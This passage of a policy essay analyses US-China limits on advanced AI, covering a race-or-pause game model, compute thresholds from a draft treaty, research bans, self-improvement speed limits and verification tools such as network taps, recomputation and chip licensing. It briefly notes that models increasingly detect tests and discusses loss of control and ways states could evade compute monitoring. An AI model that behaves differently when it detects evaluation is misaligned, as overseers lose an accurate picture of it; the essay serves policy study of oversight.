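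The understanding is a weak commitment because either president could abandon it without a formal withdrawal, a successor would have no text to follow, and a military unit could break it without being detected. It is slightly more useful as evidence of what the two presidents want now. Bessent insisted that it would not affect the competition over AI, which makes it a weak signal of restraint but also gives both presidents less reason to break it.

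The easiest improvement would be for both governments to publish the same sentence, with a definition of a major military operation. Each could then turn it into orders for its own forces. In the United States, a law would last longer. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability in the military's use of AI, but Congress has passed neither.

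## Choosing a limit on AI development that others can check

A promise reassures government B only if B can tell whether government A is keeping it. Nobody can tell whether Trump and Xi are keeping theirs, because neither government has defined a major military operation. A limit on AI development can at least be stated as a number. But the things easiest to count from outside, such as data centres, are only loosely connected to what the governments fear, which is what the AI might do. A numerical limit also won't help if one government would rather race than accept any limit.

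### Would both sides prefer a limit to a race?

Critics of a pause often argue that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine this argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a game-theory model of two states. Most of them work at KU Leuven, and two are from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

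Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Pausing here means taking every precaution rather than giving up, since one of the two states always ends up building superintelligence. If the winner paused, it keeps control of what it builds. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states equally. Racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. The best choice depends on four parameters:

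- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leading state's head start.
- **The winner's advantage (*W*)** runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*.
- **The cost of losing control (*C*)** uses a safe win as its unit. If *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Because somebody always wins in the equations, it works more like luck, and a high σ gives the weaker state a better chance.

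Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>) × *q* − 1.

It does better to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* ÷ 0.15) × (e<sup>0.15/σ</sup> − 1) × *q* − 1.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. For two equal states, *q* is 0.5 and the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If one state has a head start of 0.2, it wins 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and the leader and laggard have different thresholds. The table shows the stable outcomes, in which neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

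| | Preemption: both race | Between the two | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | *C* below 1.59 | *C* from 1.59 to 8.86. Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if not | *C* above 8.86 |
| One state ahead by 0.2 | *C* below 1.35 | *C* from 1.35 to 3.56. Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races | *C* above 3.56 |

Verification matters most in Trust, where each state wants to pause but fears being the only one. In Preemption, B would break the limit even if it were certain that A was complying, so inspectors could only tell A about the breach sooner. An agreement would also need penalties large enough to make B prefer compliance.

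These thresholds vary considerably with the assumptions. For equal states, the threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.81 if *W* is reduced to 0.7, or to 0.76 if σ is doubled. It rises to 2.93 if racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent. The 15 percent figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale.

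Writing in The New Indian Express, the public policy writer Aditya Sinha uses the model to criticise the September essay in which Amodei asked the United States to slow down while using chip controls to stay ahead of China. Sinha thinks this amounts to planning for Subversion, and points out that a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. The formulas support this, since widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the *C* at which the laggard would pause from 3.56 to 4.09. The wider lead also cuts the laggard's chance of beating a paused leader from 38 percent to 8 percent. Chip controls could therefore make an American pause safer while making a Chinese one less likely.

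The model treats each state as a single person, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that parties seeking re-election may favour short-term choices that conflict with the national interest. Officials in the same state may also assign different values to the parameters. If A's security adviser puts *C* at 3 and its president puts it at 1, the adviser would pause as long as B did, but the president would race regardless, even if the two agreed on everything else. Sinha notes that Trump set *W* at its maximum when he remarked that whoever wins with AI wins.

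Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful. They cite open letters, polls, the government safety institutes that have opened since 2023, and Biden's order on AI. Trump revoked that order, so concern can evidently grow among voters and researchers without lasting in government. The rest of this section assumes that enough people in both governments want some limit, since otherwise there would be no limit to check.

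### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare, even when both sides could gain from it, because an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. A state that opens a weapons plant to show that it holds only the permitted number of missiles also shows its rival where they are and how well it defends them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI.

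How serious this is depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so a rival can count them without going inside. But a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain legitimate trade secrets. Large AI data centres share features of both. They are conspicuous and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, train a new model and analyse intelligence. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company trains its models.

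This can rule out a deal. Suppose, for example, that A would gain 40 from an agreement, before counting any secrets it loses, and that B will sign only if it has at least a 75 percent chance of catching a breach.

| What B may examine | B's chance of catching a breach | A's loss from leaked secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The outside of data centres | 30% | 0 |
| Records of chip use | 60% | 15 |
| Everything inside | 90% | 50 |

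B rejects the first two arrangements and A rejects the third, although both want the agreement. Better analysis of the records might raise B's chance of catching a breach to 80 percent. But if that analysis also let B deduce more about A's military projects, A's loss might rise from 15 to 45, and A would refuse that too. Daley warns that AI makes this more likely, because the tools that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, and a rival can keep the records until it has better tools.

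There are two ways to solve this problem. One is to design inspections that reveal only whether A is complying, which Daley calls filterability and regards as unproven against a hostile state. The other is to choose a limit that B can check mostly from outside, as the nuclear powers did in 1963.

### The 1963 test ban

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, which would also give them a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording, but the numbers came to represent the whole dispute. As Daley explains, each number was a political judgement about how much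 doubt a government should accept, not a seismologist's calculation.

The negotiators never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, all of which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

This got both governments an agreement but left a large gap, since they could keep developing warheads through underground tests. They did not agree to limit the size of those tests, to 150 kilotons, until 1974. A similar AI agreement would cover the largest training runs and leave out work that developers can do with a few chips. Such a gap could be more damaging in AI, because small experiments can make the next permitted run more powerful.

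### What outsiders can see

The table compares four things that an agreement could limit.

| Limit on | What B can see from afar | What B needs from inside A | How A could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Large data centres, their power supply and much of the chip trade | An inventory of chips | Hide small clusters, or get more out of the permitted chips |
| Size of a training run | Whether a data centre is big enough for the run | Records of what the chips did | Split the run up, or find more efficient algorithms |
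| Research | Publications, hiring and what defectors report | Code, experiment records and interviews | Work secretly on a few chips |
| Rate of self-improvement | Very little until a new model appears | An agreed measure of the rate, and access to the developer's research | Dispute what counts as improvement |

The limits nearer the top are easier to check but less closely tied to what worries people about advanced AI. A limit on chips low enough to prevent dangerous training could also shut down many ordinary services, because the chips that train new models also run existing ones for customers. A limit on training runs avoids this problem but requires B to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

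Daley also considers a weaker rule, under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop. Both might want this rule if they expect any lead to be temporary, because it would reduce the risk of surprise. But a government that expected a short lead to become permanent would have a strong reason to keep its largest run secret.

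### The limits in the superintelligence agreement

The most detailed proposal combines several of these limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the treaty, and each could veto its decisions.

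| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approved techniques, if American and Chinese inspectors on site both consent in writing |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
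| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Using low-precision arithmetic at half their capacity, those 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and someone with an undeclared cluster would struggle to cross the upper one.

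The upper threshold is very low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the threshold. The cap in A's offer to B, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times higher than this threshold. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computing power instead and leave a wide margin for error. In the 2026 conference version, they concede that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI, forgoing useful capabilities and risking leaks of secrets through inspection. Trump would probably find losing the lead hardest to accept.

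### How long a forbidden run takes

A cluster of 10,000 chips like those in the first section's example (10¹⁵ operations a second, 40 percent utilisation) would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Limit on a training run | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Time for 100,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days |
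| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days |

These times determine how often B has to check. Suppose that B checks A once a month, and that each check has an independent 20 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run. During a run to 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips, B would check nine times and have about an 87 percent chance of catching the run before it finishes. If A used 100,000 chips, B would check at most once and have at most a 20 percent chance. Monthly checks would be almost useless for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a large data centre could exceed within hours. Enforcing a limit that low would require continuous monitoring of every large cluster.

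But larger clusters are much easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A cheat can therefore lower the chance of being caught by using a smaller cluster, but the training run will take longer.

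Better algorithms weaken this protection every year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models, which estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could reach in one year the ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and in three years the ability that takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ today. A model that now takes 10,000 chips 289 days to train could be matched in the same training time with about 1,100 chips two years from now and about 120 four years from now. The cluster that B has to find would shrink from one that intelligence services can probably locate to one that they could easily miss.

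The true rate could now be higher, because the estimate was made before this summer. Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since then because it helps to build its successors. If the yearly gain were tenfold, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. However, some of the most important improvements work much better in large runs than in small ones, so a cheat with a few hundred chips might not get their full benefit.

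A training cap also misses some gains in capability. Daley points out that a model can gain new capabilities without further training if its owner gives it more computing power to reason with each time it answers. The cap has to apply to the combined total of related runs. Otherwise a developer could carry out ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, each starting from the model the last one produced, and claim that none reached 10²⁶.

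### Restricting research

If better algorithms can make a limit on computing power ineffective, a lasting agreement may have to restrict the research that produces them. The draft treaty would ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

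Aaron Scher, who also worked on the treaty, examines how governments could check such a ban in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Checking is difficult because the research needs so little equipment. A study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that developers had produced around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

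Scher thinks it would be better to watch the researchers themselves and the point at which they try to put a secret discovery to use. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide have the skills to advance the most capable models. Most would obey the law, and Scher guesses that a ban would reduce their total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. Colleagues might report those who continued. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so people running a secret project would eventually want to use a big cluster. If the big clusters are already supervised, inspectors can review the code for each training run and ask where any unfamiliar method came from.

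Scher lists 28 possible measures, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, automated code review and lie detectors. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects, and automated review the most promising for declared organisations. None of the measures solves what he regards as the hardest problem, a secret data centre that also runs capable AI. A secret project now needs skilled people, who may reveal it, as well as chips, but it will need only the chips once AI systems can do the research themselves.

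A research ban would be far easier to check if governments adopted it before AI could replace most researchers, but they may not be alarmed enough to accept one until after that point. A ban would also give governments powers that some would misuse. Scher warns that bad actors could use the same measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and a government accused of this would have trouble proving that it was only enforcing a treaty.

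### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei wants to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. This process could make all the other limits obsolete, and he fears that it could outrun people's ability to control the results. His September essay raised the possibility of a "speed limit" on self-improvement as part of global talks, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Amodei does not want to stop AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

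His precedent was SALT, the arms talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that a satellite can count missiles, but nothing can measure how fast an AI improves itself. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

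The objection is strong, and it applies even to someone inside the company, who would still need a unit for the speed of AI development. They could measure the share of research that AI performs, but researchers and AI systems work on the same tasks, so how much each contributes is partly a matter of opinion. They could compare the test scores of successive models, but these scores are a poor guide because models can increasingly detect tests. If the two sides measured speed differently, they would argue over the limit every time a new model appeared.

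*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, includes speed limits among five principles for American legislation. The first version of these limits is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks.

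A waiting period partly answers Sinha because it depends on the dates when training ended and when the company first used the model for research, rather than on a rate that nobody can measure. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check both dates. B couldn't check either from abroad, since the public sees a model only when it is released, which may be months later. The company would also need to say which models advance the frontier and when training counts as finished, because developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run.

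The length of the wait is also a problem. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes, optimistically, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to become critical. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, closer to the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the danger. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because staff and older models can continue the research during each wait.

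For now, a waiting period makes more sense as a domestic rule than as a promise to a rival. It could help with a later international agreement by giving evaluators practice in recording how companies use their own models.

### How division affects the choice

A limit is easier to promise if fewer people have to cooperate. Limits on new chips involve few companies, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Governments can watch a supply chain that narrow without the help of every AI developer. Existing chips are more of a problem because they belong to many owners. A cap on training runs also requires the cooperation of the developers and cloud providers who keep the records, and a research ban requires that of thousands of individual scientists. A government could not honestly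 promise that every scientist would obey, although one disobedient scientist would matter much less than one forbidden training run.

The agencies and companies that would have to admit inspectors also have different secrets to protect. A military may not want foreigners in its data centres at all, while a company may worry more about competitors. The draft treaty allows lighter physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. This would make the treaty easier for A's generals to accept, but B might reasonably suspect that A would put a forbidden run at one of those sites.

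A treaty that relies on inspections can lose votes at home for opposite reasons. Suppose that 18 American senators think the inspections are too weak to catch China cheating, and another 18 think they threaten American secrets too much. The treaty would get 64 votes, three short of the 67 it needs. Stricter inspections might win over some of the first group, but they would drive other senators into the second. A limit that China and the United States could each check from outside might satisfy both groups.

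Opponents can also exploit real technical doubt. During the debate over a complete test ban, scientists found that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the dispute to show how opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, then treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban. He expects the same with AI, where someone can always imagine a cleverer way to hide a training run. If A's government responds by demanding more access, B worries more about spying and offers less, which strengthens the opponents' argument.

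To make it harder for politicians to dismiss monitoring as inadequate, Daley wants experts from both sides to test methods together before their governments commit to positions. The governments could then set a public standard for adequate monitoring, such as a 90 percent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 60 days. A senator could still call that inadequate but would have to dispute a specific figure. The international group of scientists that developed methods for monitoring nuclear tests is a precedent, although its work took two decades.

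A divided government should also consider what happens to a limit if it later cannot agree on anything. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body can tighten a threshold for 30 days in an emergency, but the change then lapses unless both the United States and China approve it. Because algorithms are becoming three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap loosens in effect. Opponents of restraint in either capital could therefore weaken the cap by blocking every revision, without having to repeal it.

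The original agreement could instead lower the cap by two-thirds each year unless both governments voted to stop the cuts. Supporters would need to win approval only once, and opponents would have to persuade the other country as well as their own. The companies would fight such a clause much harder at the start. The clause could also be too strict. If efficiency improved more slowly than expected, developers would be able to do less each year until both governments agreed to relax the schedule.

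## Checking how computing power is used

An agreed limit tells government B what to look for, but B still has to find out what government A's chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this work into four questions:

1. Did A's declared chips do the work that A says they did?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the same chips also do work that A left out?
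4. Does A have large groups of chips that it never declared?

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They describe six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions.

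A determined cheat will look for the kind of cheating B is least likely to catch. If B would catch 90 percent of false declarations and 80 percent of secret work at known sites, but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden data centre. B's chance of catching the breach is then 30 percent, and catching 99 percent of false declarations instead of 90 would not raise it.

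### Finding the chips

A would start by giving B an inventory of its large clusters and their owners. B's inspectors could visit some of the sites and count the chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, using hard-to-copy identifiers and tamper-evident cameras.

B could check a random sample of chips instead of following every one. If A had moved 10,000 of its million declared chips to a secret site, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that A couldn't produce (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The method is less reliable for chips that companies bought before the agreement, because B would have to reconstruct where they went.

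Inspectors could also check data centres the way the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants, by reviewing their designs and visiting them during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the facts that can be verified today or in the near future.

Chips could also help to show where they are. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, an American bill called the Chip Security Act would require advanced US-made chips to include a way to verify their location, mainly to prevent smuggling. But China would have reason to doubt location reports from chips in US data centres, because American companies would have designed those chips.

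### Confirming what the declared chips did

Counting chips does not show B what they are computing. Oxford Martin AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, notes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

One such tool is recomputation. During a training run, developers regularly save snapshots of the model. B could pick a random stretch of training between two snapshots, rerun it with the code and data A declared, and check whether the result matches the second snapshot. A mismatch would suggest that A trained the model differently or made a mistake in its records. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fabricate records that pass this test, so B would need further tests of the code and data.

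Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to add recomputation to existing data centres. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff wrote the draft superintelligence treaty, and presents the design as a working draft for other specialists to criticise. It has five steps:

1. Network taps, which copy traffic without interrupting it, sit on every data cable into or out of a group of A's chips.
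2. The taps turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
3. B receives only the hashes. A keeps the data itself, or enough information to recreate it.
4. B later picks some hashes at random, and A feeds the matching data into a sealed computer room inside its own data centre.
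5. At least three sets of computers repeat the work and compare their results. A trusts one set, B trusts another and a third party trusts the third. They release a verdict only if they agree, and A and B both see it.

A can't secretly change its records later, because the new data would not match the hashes B already holds. The taps must be designed carefully, since B would rely on them and A would fear that they leak secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps that don't require a chip both sides trust.

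B can learn a lot from a small number of samples. Cankaya gives these figures for the chance of finding at least one false record:

| Records checked | If 1% of records are false | If 0.1% of records are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

These percentages do not depend on A's total amount of work, so B needs about as many samples to check a huge data centre as a small one. They hold only if every check of a false record exposes it.

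That assumption requires very exact recomputation. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which chips add numbers. A would therefore have to record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled at once. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding for a model with four billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

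The system is easier to apply to models serving customers than to models in training, which is a drawback for enforcing a cap on training runs. A few hundred chips can answer users' questions by themselves, and taps around them can record the text that goes in and out. A large training run needs many more chips, which constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so B must either put the taps around the whole cluster or monitor traffic inside it.

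Monitoring traffic inside a data centre costs much more than monitoring it from around the outside. In an estimate last updated in April 2026, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the initial cost of taps around a data centre at less than 0.01 percent of the centre's cost, and of optical taps inside it at about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million around the outside and $20 million to $150 million inside. The inside taps would record only a random sample of the traffic.

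### Looking for undeclared work

Secret work uses electricity and time. A declared job of a given size should take a predictable amount of both, so B can compare power meter readings with what A's declared work should have needed. If the chips used more power or finished later than expected, they may also have been running undeclared work.

How useful this is to B depends on the limit B is trying to enforce. Suppose A has a site with 100,000 of the chips in the first section's example, and B's estimates can be wrong by 5 percent. A could do the work of 5,000 chips without B noticing. Those chips would take about 16 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, 19 months to reach 10²⁶ and less than six days to reach 10²⁴. Meters this accurate could help to enforce A's offer but would be almost useless for enforcing the draft treaty's ban. If A could combine the unnoticed capacity of ten such sites, it would reach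 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 months.

B could also make secret work less useful by limiting what can leave the data centre. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes sending all of A's traffic through a checkpoint and recomputing a random sample of the outputs. The more accurately a permitted computation predicts an output, the less of a secret computation's results that output can carry. This only works if data has no other way out, so B would have to inspect the building as well as the cables.

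Another method checks that a machine's memory has no room for a secret model. B fills the memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. The servers could not do their normal work during that time, so B could use this method only occasionally.

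None of these methods helps with a data centre that B doesn't know about. Satellite images, suppliers' records and financial audits can all point to one, but Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements because a state could evade each one. They are still useful, because hiding a large building takes more money and more contractors, any of whom might talk.

There are already many possible witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one of them would report it, compared with 18 percent for a carefully chosen team of 20.

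Division inside A helps B check whether A is complying. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement might report an employer that secretly broke a limit. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that A's government can't silence witnesses without B noticing. Interviews could also expose people who try to keep a secret but give inconsistent accounts.

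If AI systems replace many of these witnesses, developers could train the systems to refuse forbidden work and try to report it, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Someone could remove that training, but would then be another possible witness.

Intelligence gathering is the layer of checking that depends least on A's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But other countries may find such evidence hard to confirm.

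### Protecting A's secrets

Because an inspection that proves compliance may also help an attacker, as Daley warned, A needs to know exactly what B's equipment sends out.

In Cankaya's system, a glass splitter copies everything that B's tap sends out. A recalculates the hashes from its own data and checks that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts such as the splitter, which does no computing. This matters because nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

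A and B could also share a data centre for the checks. Baker and colleagues describe one in which B supplies and operates the computers, while A supervises the building and controls what leaves it. A could bring in large amounts of secret data, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines a shared data centre with special hardware in the data centres that B wants to check. According to the paper, such a scheme is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Checking small mobile devices that contain AI, such as weapons, would be far harder politically.

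Confidential computing offers some of this protection. A and B can both read a program in advance, and each then encrypts its data for that program only. The chip is supposed to run the program without showing either side the other's data. Oxford Martin AIGI says that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this for less sensitive work on a limited scale. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, but checking a hostile state would be very different from a cooperative test with one company.

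Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret data behind it, could eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, B could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.03 percent of that day's work broke the rules. Proofs for a model 100 times larger might take ten times as much computing. Researchers also have to make the proofs reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

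### Guarantees built into the chips

A chip could do some of the checking itself. Many chips already have secure boot, a feature meant to let them run only approved system software. That software could sign a record of every job, giving B a more precise account than any outside sensor could.

A more ambitious option is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Even chips in hidden data centres would soon become useless without new licences. But this would also give B a way to switch off A's computers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting A issue the licences while B watches.

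The security of current chips is a more immediate problem. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 weaknesses in the technologies that Intel and AMD use for confidential computing and related protections. Manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in a chip's physical design once the chip is made. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Baker and colleagues note that the supply has grown since that estimate.

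### What is ready now

| Method | State of development | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | In use in other fields | Relatively cheap, with little preparation |
| Taps around a data centre | Parts on sale, but the secure version needs testing | Less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost |
| Taps inside a data centre | Optical parts on sale, but their use in AI clusters needs testing | About 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost. Taps on copper cables need at least a year before manufacture |
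| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors may be simple, but the analysis is unfinished | Up to one per chip, or one per server rack for a rougher estimate |
| Cankaya's complete system | Working draft | Target of under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1%, with installation in weeks or months |
| Shared data centre and special hardware | Proposal | A few years with serious effort |
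| Confidential computing | On sale, but unlikely to withstand a hostile state | Serious investment for highly sensitive work |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working research systems | 803 seconds on one chip for each proof in the example above |

The figures for the complete system are Cankaya's design goals, so they are weak evidence of what it would cost. The estimates for taps have a firmer basis because stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt, for instance, uses 60 such devices to copy and timestamp its traffic.

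This work has received little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of hardware guarantees, and another $2 million to $10 million expected from an announcement in 2025. They recommend building prototypes and letting expert hackers attack them before manufacturing the hardware in large numbers.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, sort the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. The methods in this section fit these categories fairly well. Site visits and interviews are forms of oversight, recomputation and cryptography supply proof, and taps and chip features are infrastructure. The researchers regard the three approaches as complementary. They also say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing,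 and do not claim to have a system ready for the two governments to use.

### Combining layers and sorting alarms

Several imperfect checks can together catch most breaches. Suppose B has three, each with a 40 percent chance of catching a breach. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so together they catch about 78 percent of breaches. But if all three miss the same breaches, they catch only 40 percent. Taps, power meters and recomputation could all miss the same breaches if B uses them only at declared sites, since none would detect a hidden one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* therefore recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

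False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose B monitors 200 sites, each with a 2 percent chance of producing a false alarm in a given year. B should expect four false alarms a year, or 40 in a decade. If A commits one breach in that decade and B has an 80 percent chance of catching it, B should expect 0.8 real alarms. Only 0.8 of the 40.8 expected alarms, about 2 percent, would be real.

Adding layers can make this worse. If B used three independent layers with that false alarm rate and investigated every alarm, it would have about 12 false alarms a year instead of four. If B instead used a single layer and cut its false alarm rate to 0.2 percent, it would have four false alarms in a decade, and about 17 percent of all alarms would be real. A small improvement in accuracy could therefore help B more than another sensor.

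Cankaya points out that false alarms can also protect a cheat, who can blame a malfunction. The proposal includes thorough testing before the system is used, so that both governments know which faults are common, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest. Diplomats as well as engineers need to work out how B should respond when it can't tell whether the cause was an accident, a rogue company or a government decision.

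### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

They expect China to sign an agreement and secretly ignore it, while American law forces American companies to comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and Soviet conduct during the Cold War as precedents. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in leading AI models and the hardware to run them.

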